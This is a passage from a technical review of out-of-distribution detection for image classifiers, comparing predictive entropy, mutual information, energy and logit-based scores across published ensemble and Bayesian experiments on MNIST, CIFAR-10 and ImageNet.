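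In the experiment closest to OOD detection, Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish drawings of tall and wide rectangles, then showed them random polygons with three to five corners. Uncertainty rose for both the Laplace approximation and the ensemble. The Laplace approximation's total uncertainty was about five times the ensemble's, and almost all of its increase was epistemic, while the ensemble's increase was partly epistemic and partly aleatoric.

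These are average uncertainties, not AUROCs. The Laplace approximation was also far more uncertain than the ensemble about nearly square rectangles, so its higher scores on polygons don't prove that it separated them better from familiar shapes. The comparison does show that the split between "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty can change greatly while the formula and the inputs stay the same.

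It is also hard to say which split is right for the nearly square rectangles. Wimmer and colleagues expected mainly aleatoric uncertainty, which roughly matches the ensemble's estimates, but the Laplace approximation gave mainly epistemic uncertainty. A rectangle slightly taller than it is wide still has a definite label. Because the training shapes were well separated, many boundaries would have fitted them, and models could reasonably differ in where they place the boundary. The Laplace split is therefore at least as defensible as the expected one.

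### Digits that are ambiguous on purpose

Standard image benchmarks contain few ambiguous pictures, which hides one of predictive entropy's main weaknesses. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST to expose it. Half the images are ordinary MNIST digits and half are deliberately ambiguous. They made each ambiguous image by blending two digits inside a generative network, much as Smith and Gal did, and drew several labels for it from an ensemble's predictions. The classifier trains on these images, so they are ambiguous but familiar. The OOD inputs are pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

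Mukhoti and colleagues compared the entropy of a single network's prediction with a score called feature density. To compute feature density, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the feature vectors that the trained network produced for its training images. They then measured how much density the combined Gaussians give to a new image's features. Low density marks the image as unfamiliar. These are the AUROCs for separating Dirty-MNIST from clothing:

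| Network | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well with all three networks. Many clothing images had the same entropy as ambiguous digits, and a better posterior would not remove this overlap, because the digits really are ambiguous. The measure caused that part of the failure. The models also contributed, since a single network's entropy on clothing ranged from low to high.

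Feature density avoids the confusion because it isn't affected by how ambiguous the label is, but it depends heavily on the network. LeNet and VGG-16 gave some clothing images nearly the same features as digits, an example of feature collapse. Using the ResNet with spectral normalisation nearly eliminated this overlap. The ResNet has connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, which helps preserve differences between images, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The density score also needs only one network, so good OOD detection doesn't always require disagreement between models.

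Single networks have no mutual information, so the table does not compare it with predictive entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two using active learning. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and used each score to select five more images at a time, up to 300, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. If a score favours ambiguous images, most of the selections are wasted.

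Test accuracy never rose much above 50% with a single network's entropy, but it reached 70% with feature density and 240 labels. The mutual information of a three-network ensemble also did clearly better than its predictive entropy. When the pool contained only ordinary digits, the two ensemble scores performed much more similarly. The classifier needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy using mutual information and 185 using predictive entropy.

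This comparison is somewhat biased towards mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues used an ensemble's mutual information to filter junk-like images out of the ambiguous digits, which removed the kind of blended image most likely to get a high mutual information score later. They discarded that ensemble and trained new networks for the experiments, which reduces the bias but may not eliminate it. Active learning also tests how well a score identifies useful examples to label, so the result is only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

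Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why predictive entropy can do well on ordinary benchmarks. If familiar images have almost no label noise, high predictive entropy must come from disagreement between models, and little else can confound the score. They suggest this is why earlier studies found predictive entropy better than mutual information. An evaluation without ambiguous familiar inputs therefore can't reveal the failure that Dirty-MNIST was built to test.

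### When a single network must be inconsistent

Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that a single network's entropy cannot always rank inputs as an ensemble's mutual information does. Suppose an ensemble has the same predictive entropy on two inputs but higher mutual information on the first. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the networks' expected entropy, so the expected entropy must be lower on the first input. At least one network must therefore have lower entropy on the first input than on the second, even though the ensemble's mutual information indicates that the first is less familiar, and someone who trains only one network might get that one.

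In a small demonstration, five networks learned to classify points on a line, with ambiguous labels around −4 and 4 and no training data between −2 and 2. In the gap, some networks were confident and others were not, and they disagreed about the class. The ensemble's mutual information was high only in the gap, while its predictive entropy was high both there and around the ambiguous points.

This success depended on the networks disagreeing. On the two interlocking crescents that Ulmer and Cinà also used, an ensemble of three networks had high predictive entropy only near the boundary between the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that all the networks generalise in the same way because the data are simple. An exact posterior over a flexible enough set of models could include other ways to extend the boundary, so the low entropy elsewhere is at least partly the models' fault.

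Mukhoti and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and got better results for mutual information than Wimmer and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, the average mutual information of a five-network ensemble fell from 0.457 with 10% of the data to 0.048 with all of it. A single network's entropy changed much less, staying between 0.23 and 0.32. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble's mutual information roughly halved over the same range, while its expected entropy fell by two thirds. Both groups used the same formula on the same dataset, but with different networks and training procedures.

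### Disagreement at a fixed level of confidence

The average mutual information of an ensemble usually rises on unfamiliar inputs, but this could happen just because the individual networks become less confident. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement contributes anything beyond that. They trained ten kinds of five-network ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each image they measured the variance of the networks' probabilities and the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which they defined as

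$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{mk}^2\right).$$

As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images than on ordinary test images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average individual uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared. It was only a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both. They found the same pattern with mutual information.

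If disagreement has the same distribution on shifted and unshifted images at every level of average individual uncertainty, it provides no extra evidence about whether an image is shifted. Its rise on shifted images then comes entirely from the networks' lower confidence. In that case, expected entropy, which is supposed to measure only label noise, would work just as well for detecting the shift.

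Abe and colleagues contrast the ensembles with a Gaussian process regression in which the label noise varies with the input. Its exact posterior variance was much higher away from the training data, even where the noise level was the same. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble should not be treated as true posterior samples.

The contrast doesn't fully isolate the effect of the posterior, because it also replaces classification with regression, where disagreement and noise can vary independently. But they don't have to move together in classification either. In the earlier logistic regression example, an input at distance 10 along the first direction has an expected entropy of 0.03 bits and a mutual information of 0.14 bits. A familiar input to which every model gives a probability of 0.997 has the same expected entropy but no mutual information. With an adequate posterior, models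 can therefore disagree more even when their individual uncertainty is the same, and the absence of this extra disagreement in these ensembles is a failure of the models.

The finding may not extend to OOD inputs from new classes, because none of the shifted sets consisted of such inputs. The test images came from sets such as CINIC10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from another source, and from artificially blurred or noisy versions of the originals. Networks might disagree differently about a fox, which belongs to none of the ten classes, than about an unusual photograph of a cat.

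Abe and colleagues also found that high disagreement among the networks often marked images that a larger network would classify better, whether or not the images were OOD. The variance of the networks' probabilities equals the amount by which averaging their predictions lowers the Brier score, the squared distance between a prediction and the true label. For each image, they compared this improvement with the improvement from using one larger network instead. The two had a correlation of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 test images.

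### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

An ensemble's disagreement also depends on what counts as one model. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed this by sorting models into groups, averaging the predictions within each group and treating every group as a single member. The chain rule for mutual information then divides the original disagreement into two parts:

$$\text{all disagreement} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups}.$$

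Mutual information computed from the group averages measures only the disagreement between groups. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average of the whole population of models, so this disagreement approaches zero. Suppose the models' probabilities have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance approximation gives a mutual information of about 0.12 bits. Averaging independent models in groups of four divides the variance by four, so mutual information falls to about 0.03 bits, even though the original models disagree as much as before.

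Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN house numbers as the OOD inputs. The groupings ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Predictive entropy was the same in every grouping because the average over all 24 networks never changed. Mutual information on the house numbers fell towards zero as the groups grew, and its AUROC gradually declined.

Moving from 24 single networks to two groups of 12 contributed to the decline in two ways: it averages away variance within the groups, and it leaves only two members to compare. When the probabilities lie close together, the averaging lowers the expected mutual information by a factor of 12, and having fewer members lowers it by a further factor of about 2. The experiment therefore shows the collapse clearly but slightly exaggerates how much of it comes from averaging.

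The collapse also occurs when uncertainty is measured by variance instead of entropy. Kirsch fitted a curve to four points using ten groups of regression networks, and the groups' predictions converged as each group grew from 1 to 64 networks. Groups of decision trees did the same. Predictive variance adds up correctly in regression, but it can't include disagreement that averaging has removed.

Very wide networks might do something similar internally, since each layer combines the outputs of many units. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling and looked for it by training ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and making their hidden layers up to 128 times wider. The OOD inputs were images of clothing. The table's second column gives the difference between the average mutual information on OOD and ID inputs.

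| Relative width | OOD–ID gap in mutual information | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap shrank by 47%, but the AUROC of mutual information rose slightly. Mutual information also fell on familiar digits, so the smaller gap did not worsen detection. The collapse still matters to anyone who reads the score as an amount of uncertainty or keeps a fixed threshold while changing the network. It can also damage the ranking. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first described the effect of width in a 2024 preprint, found considerably worse OOD detection when they trained such networks on CIFAR-10.

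### Why wider networks agree

To test the explanation, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which rows and columns of its weight matrices to keep. Training rewarded selections that differed from one another and still classified the digits well. The extracted networks recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble of equally wide networks. This fits implicit ensembling but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges, because rewarding different selections is likely to create some disagreement itself. The extracted ensemble was also worse than the original network at detecting OOD inputs by predictive entropy.

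Kirsch connects the collapse, more speculatively, to the theory of infinitely wide networks. According to this argument, training takes every such network to the same function, whatever its random starting weights, so the members of an ensemble no longer disagree. This is true only if the networks output zero before training. Otherwise, each trained function keeps part of its random starting function away from the training data, which is the source of disagreement that Young identified.

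An exact posterior need not collapse as a network gets wider. Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, which can keep a large variance where data are missing. When wide ensembles stop disagreeing, the models are therefore at fault, not mutual information. The ensembles in Young's 2026 experiments lost their disagreement through training across many datasets rather than through width.

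Disagreement can also disappear because the individual models get better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. In an informal note from March 2021, Kirsch considered an ensemble in which every member gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes on such inputs, as methods that train on OOD examples often encourage. Predictive entropy then approaches its maximum and mutual information approaches zero. A more accurate posterior would not raise mutual information if every plausible model made the same prediction. For these models, predictive entropy is the better score, provided that few familiar inputs are ambiguous.

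## Benchmark comparisons of the two scores on image data

Predictive entropy beats mutual information in most published comparisons on image data. The gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points of AUROC, and mutual information wins in a few tests. Mukhoti and colleagues pointed out that most image benchmarks favour predictive entropy because they contain few ambiguous in-distribution images.

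Malinin and Gales (2018) reported an early sign of this in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. They sampled models with Monte Carlo dropout and measured the AUROC of both scores.

| Training data | OOD images | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.906 | 0.837 |
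| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.892 | 0.869 |

Sampling multiple models added little here. The entropy of one ordinary network reached 0.908 on the house numbers and 0.914 on LSUN, slightly better than the dropout network's predictive entropy.

Malinin and Gales attribute the good results for entropy to the data, since the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are distinct and their labels have little noise. To test this, they added heavy random noise to the MNIST images during both training and evaluation. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, while the pixel values ranged from −1 to 1. The AUROC of predictive entropy fell to 0.584 and that of mutual information to 0.791, so mutual information now did better, although neither score still performed well. The 0.584 may belong to the ordinary network rather than the dropout network, because the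 entropy figures are identical for both and the noise-free value of 0.988 doesn't match the 0.992 in the main comparison.

The same experiment included a Prior Network, a single network that directly outputs a second-order distribution. Malinin and Gales trained it to output a flat distribution on examples of OOD data and a sharp one on familiar data. With the noise added, its mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.223, so familiar digits usually scored higher than the OOD characters. Differential entropy, which measures how evenly the second-order distribution covers all possible probability vectors, separated the two sets almost perfectly on the same outputs, with an AUROC of 0.998. A flat distribution over ten-class predictions has only 16% of the maximum mutual information, so familiar images can score higher. The 0.998 is less informative about ensembles, because nobody trains their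 members to produce flat second-order distributions on unfamiliar inputs.

### Five networks on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the scores on larger photographs. They trained an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their nine OOD sets ranged from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. These are the averages over all nine:

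| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Expected entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, even though it needs five times the compute. Expected entropy, which supposedly measures only label noise, did as well as predictive entropy, so adding mutual information to it brought no benefit on average.

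On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, mutual information had a respectable AUROC of 0.82, but its FPR95 was 90%, compared with 57% for predictive entropy. The problem was the 5% of familiar images with the highest mutual information, which outscored 90% of the iNaturalist images. A detector that uses mutual information must therefore either raise many false alarms on those familiar images or miss nearly all of the unfamiliar ones.

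Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure of mutual information (MI) to the networks' individual uncertainty. On most OOD images, every network gave a fairly flat prediction, so the networks could not disagree much. In their words, "MI is failing because Av. H is performing well", where Av. H is expected entropy.

The bound from expected entropy only partly explains low mutual information. With 200 classes, five networks could each spread their probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes. Expected entropy would then be 5.3 bits, and mutual information would still be 2.3 bits, the maximum for five networks. Expected entropy lowers this maximum only when it exceeds 5.3 bits. Below that level, low mutual information means that the networks spread their probability over much the same classes, so it reflects the models as well as the formula.

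Xia and Bouganis also compared familiar and OOD images that had the same expected entropy. On two of the three OOD sets they plotted, mutual information had almost the same distribution as on familiar images. On the third, Textures, it was slightly higher, and predictive entropy outperformed expected entropy. Abe and colleagues had found the same pattern on shifted photographs of known classes. Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet result extends it to images from new classes, where one might expect the networks to disagree more.

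### Why an ensemble still helps

If disagreement contributes so little, the ensemble's advantage over a single network needs another explanation. Xia and Bouganis argue that each network is itself an OOD detector, and that different networks miss different images. Averaging their scores lets one network's high score make up for another's low one.

They make this precise by rescaling a network's uncertainty score into a probability $q_m$ that the image is OOD. For an image that really is OOD, Jensen's inequality gives

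$$-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m\right)\leq \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\log_2 q_m\right).$$

The left side is the penalty for the averaged detector, and the right side is the average penalty for the separate ones. If two networks give the image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the averaged detector's penalty is 0.74 bits, while the average for the separate ones is 0.94 bits. The same inequality holds for familiar images, with $1-q_m$ in place of $q_m$.

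This guarantee is limited because it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one, and concerns a logarithmic penalty, which can improve without any change in AUROC or FPR95. Averaging the five networks' entropies lowered mean FPR95 from 62.1% to 57.5%, which supports the account better than the inequality does.

If an ensemble is an average of detectors, a better detector should make a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis therefore tried energy, a score computed from a network's logits $v_1,\dots,v_K$ before the softmax:

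$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{v_k}.$$

Large logits give a low energy, which marks the image as familiar. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 2, so energy uses information that the softmax discards. Energy from a single network had a mean FPR95 of 47.7%, well below that of every ensemble score based on probabilities. Averaging energy over the five networks lowered it to 43.4%, the best result in the comparison, with a mean AUROC of 0.902.

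Averaged energy doesn't measure disagreement between networks, because two networks with energies of −10 and −20 have the same average as two that both have −15. Its success shows that much of the evidence about unfamiliar images was in the size of the logits, but it doesn't show whether the spread of logits between networks adds anything.

### Images that make networks confident

ImageNet-O is the exception to these results. Its creators selected OOD images on which a trained ResNet made confident predictions. Xia and Bouganis report that mutual information was the best score on this set. They suggest that each of the five networks was more confident on these images, so the networks could disagree more. Similarly, a machine translation model sometimes copies an unfamiliar sentence with great confidence instead of translating it, and measures of disagreement can detect this.

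ImageNet-O contains images selected for their low-entropy predictions, which puts predictive entropy at a disadvantage. Its FPR95 on these images was 77.5%. Mutual information benefits if an image that fools one network doesn't fool another in the same way. It also outperformed entropy on Smith and Gal's adversarial examples, which had a similar bias. The two results suggest that disagreement between networks is most useful for detecting confident errors, but they don't show how common such errors are among the unfamiliar images that a deployed classifier receives.

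### Small training sets and the choice of prior

With little training data, many models fit about equally well, so disagreement among them should be more informative. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, using variational inference and drawing 500 networks from each approximate posterior. They trained a small LeNet-5 on MNIST and a larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with four OOD sets for each. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four sets.

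| Training images | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Largest expected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MNIST | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.892 |
| 1,000 from MNIST | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| 5,000 from MNIST | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.964 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.687 | 0.926 |

On MNIST, predictive entropy and mutual information scored close to each other, with mutual information slightly ahead for the smallest training set. Most of that lead came from one OOD set, Japanese characters, on which mutual information scored 0.861 and predictive entropy 0.753. On CIFAR-10, mutual information performed very poorly, scoring only 0.564 on Textures compared with 0.969 for predictive entropy.

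Raina and Schmah also report FPR95, but they treat OOD images as positive. Their figure is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images, so it can't be compared with the FPR95 of Xia and Bouganis. For mutual information on Textures it was 55%, which means the other 45% of CIFAR-10 images scored below nearly every texture. Given the AUROC of 0.564, the 55% must have outscored a randomly chosen texture at least three quarters of the time. The Bayesian network classified 88% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so most of that 55% must be images it got right, and a few ambiguous pictures can't explain the result.

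Raina and Schmah attribute the difference between the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results to the networks' priors. The CIFAR-10 network had a Gaussian prior built from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the MNIST network was not pretrained and had a mixture of two Gaussians as its prior. They argue that a flexible prior with several peaks represents epistemic uncertainty better, which would make mutual information more reliable.

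The experiments don't isolate this cause, because the dataset, the network and the pretraining changed along with the prior. The MNIST prior also has only one peak, because both of its components are centred on zero. Their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, which gives the mixture somewhat heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

A detail of the training weakens the explanation further. Variational inference penalises the distance between each weight's approximate posterior, here a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and its prior. The exact penalty for a mixture has no simple formula, so Raina and Schmah replaced it with an upper bound, the weighted average of the penalties for the two components. Writing out that average gives

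$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\pi_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,s^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma_i^2)\big) = -\ln s+\frac{\mu^2+s^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{\pi_i}{\sigma_i^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The penalty for a single Gaussian prior has the same form, with one over its variance in place of the last sum. The mixture gave weight 0.75 to the narrow component and 0.25 to the wide one, so the sum is $0.75/0.01+0.25/0.25=76$. Training with this bound is therefore the same as using a single Gaussian prior with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{76}$, or about 0.115. In effect, the MNIST network's prior was no more flexible than the CIFAR-10 network's.

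Pretraining is a more plausible cause. If the prior keeps all the sampled networks close to the same pretrained solution, they may differ too little, or in the wrong places, for their disagreement to be useful. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since the predictive entropy of 500 sampled networks (0.912) barely beat the entropy of one ordinary fine-tuned network (0.905). On MNIST with 1,000 images, the gap was much larger (0.918 versus 0.733). Settling the question would require an experiment that varies only the pretraining.

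The largest expected logit was more dependable than either standard score. Raina and Schmah compute it by averaging each class's logit over the sampled networks and taking the largest average. A low value indicates an OOD image. This score had the highest mean AUROC on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with 1,000 images, a more elaborate score did marginally better, at 0.938. It compares an image's expected logits with those of its nearest training images, and raises the result if the image is not clearly closest to one class. Like averaged energy, both scores depend on the size of the logits but not on their spread across networks.

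### Mutual information against other measures of disagreement

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) judge mutual information more favourably, concluding in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that it performs best for OOD detection. They compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty, using the loss-based definition with which Sale, Hofman and colleagues defended mutual information. Logarithmic loss gives mutual information, and the Brier score gives the average squared distance between the models' probabilities and their mean. Zero-one loss, which counts only wrong labels, gives a measure that is positive only if some models prefer a different class from the averaged prediction.

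For an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| OOD images | Mutual information | Squared distance | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The order was the same with dropout and with a Laplace approximation. But none of these OOD comparisons includes predictive entropy or expected entropy. They show that mutual information measures disagreement well, but not whether disagreement is the right thing to measure. The result is compatible with everything Xia and Bouganis found.

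*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), an earlier version of this work, also used ImageNet as the familiar data. With dropout, and with house numbers as the OOD images, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.969 and squared distance only 0.580. The large number of classes probably explains much of the gap. Suppose two models each spread their probability evenly over a different half of 1,000 classes. Their mutual information is 1 bit, but their average squared distance is only 0.001, because each probability is tiny. If the two models instead give one class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and a second class the rest, they barely disagree and their mutual information is only 0.007 bits, yet their squared distance rises to 0.005.

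The figure of 0.969 also shows that mutual information can work well on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues applied dropout only before the network's final layer, so all the sampled networks shared the same features. If this sampling spreads the logits by a similar small amount on every image, mutual information is highest where the predictions are flattest, so it ranks images much as entropy does. This may explain its high score. Mutual information did worse on ImageNet-O, with an AUROC of 0.711 for dropout and 0.789 for the Laplace approximation.

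### Two components that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) directly tests whether mutual information and expected entropy measure different things. It computes both scores for twelve methods that produce second-order distributions, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and measures the rank correlation between the two scores. This correlation is 1 if both scores put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

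On ImageNet, the correlation between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. An image with a high aleatoric score almost always had a high epistemic score too, so the two scores gave largely the same information.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have less data from which to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by correlating human annotators' disagreement, a stand-in for true label noise, with the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and got at most 0.45. That figure is rough, since a handful of annotators gives a noisy measure of ambiguity and noise lowers a correlation. A more careful estimate might be higher, but it would have to be much higher to account for values near 0.99.

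The two scores could rank images almost identically and still produce the ImageNet-200 results, where expected entropy detected OOD images far better than mutual information did, if the relation between them changes at high uncertainty. Both scores rise as predictions go from confident to moderately uncertain, and most familiar images lie in that range. When every network's prediction becomes very flat, expected entropy keeps rising but mutual information can fall. This would barely affect a correlation computed mainly on familiar images, but it does affect the results of an OOD benchmark.

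Mucsányi and colleagues also ran an OOD test, using ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. For each method, they tried up to fourteen ways of computing a score from its output. The best score often did not measure disagreement. A shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network, performed no better than an ordinary network when the standard epistemic score replaced its best score.

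The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, performed best in this test. Its developers tune the score on examples of OOD data, and in this test those examples were corrupted images of the same severity as the test images. When the severity changed by one level, the method lost its advantage. The feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues came last, with an AUROC of 0.675, although it had been almost perfect at distinguishing clothing from digits.

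### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the source

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more radical objection to both predictive entropy and mutual information. The paper argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels is correct, while OOD detection is about whether the image came from the training distribution. A classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar image and can also mislabel an unfamiliar one with confidence.

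Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one official label, so their ambiguity occurs naturally, whereas Dirty-MNIST's was added deliberately. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select the ImageNet images to which more than one label applies. Networks were much less certain about these images than about others in ImageNet. Uncertainty-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when these images were the in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, was the out-of-distribution data.

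The opposite error, mistaking OOD images for familiar ones, was at least as frequent. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD sets, using four scores computed from the logits: the largest softmax probability, the largest logit, entropy and energy. Mean FPR95 was 66.5% for the largest softmax probability and above 60% for each of the others, so more than half of the OOD images passed as familiar. Larger networks did better but still made many errors. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the largest softmax probability was 83% for a small ResNet-18 and 56% for ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

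In some cases the network never learned the features needed to recognize OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and found that it confidently classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, although a real detector has no OOD images to train on. Even with features from ViT-G/14, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but a non-linear classifier might do better.

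All 14 networks were single models, so these figures don't directly measure disagreement. Li and colleagues argue separately that as familiar data accumulates, the posterior narrows around one model and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar images can still appear. They illustrate this with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

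That experiment kept the features fixed and modeled uncertainty only in how to combine them, the setting where a posterior narrows most easily. The general claim is too strong, because exact mutual information stays high in Young's example with the unknown bit, no matter how much familiar data is added. The objection therefore holds for the posteriors that people compute in practice, and for any model built on the assumption that the unfamiliar region behaves like the familiar one.

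Despite the critique, uncertainty can still be useful as a detection score. Classifiers are often unsure of the label when an input is unfamiliar, and Li and colleagues themselves describe the largest softmax probability as highly competitive with more elaborate methods. However, there is no guarantee that label uncertainty and unfamiliarity will occur together on the next set of images.

### How the test images settle the ranking

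A benchmark's AUROC is an average over pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, so it depends on which images the designers include. If a score has an AUROC of 0.95 against clear familiar images and 0.60 against ambiguous ones, its overall AUROC is 0.943 when 2% of the familiar images are ambiguous and 0.88 when 20% are. Removing ambiguous images from a dataset therefore raises the measured performance of predictive entropy without any change to the networks or the formula, but a hospital or a factory can't remove its ambiguous cases.

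The choice of OOD images matters as much. On the nine sets of Xia and Bouganis, averaged energy was the best score overall. On Near-ImageNet-200, which contains classes similar to the training classes, it had an AUROC of 0.776, below both mutual information (0.779) and predictive entropy (0.797). Averaged energy would therefore have ranked last of the three on a benchmark made only of near OOD images, while mutual information would have ranked first if all the images were like those in ImageNet-O. The overall average also weights each set equally, so colonoscopy frames and random noise count as much as photographs of everyday objects.

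Hofman and colleagues give the same warning about their own result, noting that new classes, changed image quality and artificial distortions separate from familiar data in different ways. Results don't carry over reliably between datasets either. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked their methods on thirteen tasks, first using CIFAR-10 and then ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 on nine of the tasks.

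## Measures that keep the dispersion, and how they perform

Suppose two models in a two-class problem give a picture logits of 4 and 12 for "cat". The logit variance is 16, but the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.999994, so predictive entropy is 0.07 bits and mutual information is 0.01 bits. Doubling both logits quadruples the variance to 64 but lowers predictive entropy to 0.002 bits. Measuring disagreement before the softmax would preserve this spread.

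The spread is less clearly a warning. Both models assign "cat" a probability of at least 98%. If the picture does show a cat, the logarithmic penalty is 0.026 bits at a logit of 4 and almost zero at 12, so training does little to push the two logits toward the same value. One network might produce logits three times as large as the other's on every image. The logit variance would then be 1 on a picture with logits of 1 and 3, and 16 on the picture with logits of 4 and 12, so a detector based on raw variance would flag the clearest pictures of cats first.

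Averaged energy and the largest expected logit did well on image benchmarks, but they measure the size of the logits rather than how much the models differ.

### Logit disagreement

Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, removes a common scale by normalising the logits. Take the class that the averaged prediction favours, and let $z_m$ be its logit in model $m$, with any value that isn't positive replaced by a tiny positive constant. The normalised logits and the score are

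$$w_m=\frac{z_m}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}z_j},\qquad D=\frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m^2}.$$

If all the logits are equal, every weight is $1/M$ and $D=M$. If one model's logit is much larger than the others, $D$ is close to 1. A high score means the models agree, so a detector flags inputs with low scores.

The formula is the effective sample size. Statisticians use it when they reweight samples from one distribution to represent another, to estimate how many equally weighted samples the reweighted set is equivalent to. In the original argument, observing a new label means weighting each posterior sample by the probability that model gave the label. If every model gave it the same probability, the weights stay the same. Raina replaces those probabilities with logits. The argument then no longer holds, because adding 10 to all of one model's logits changes its weight but not its predictions, so the score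 has to be justified by its empirical results.

Some algebra shows what the score measures. If the logits have mean $\bar z$ and variance $v$, their sum is $M\bar z$ and the sum of their squares is $M(\bar z^2+v)$, so

$$D=\frac{M}{1+v/\bar z^2}.$$

$D$ depends only on the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. For logits of 4 and 12, the ratio is 0.25 and $D$ is 1.6 out of a possible 2. Logits of 1 and 3, or 8 and 24, give the same value.

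At a fixed mean logit, independent contributions to the variance add to this ratio in full, as they do in regression. But the ratio doesn't grow with distance. In the earlier logistic example, the mean logit was $2\delta$ and the variance $\delta^2$, so the ratio would be 0.25 at every distance $\delta$ if negative logits weren't replaced. The ratio also can't exceed $M-1$ for $M$ non-negative numbers.

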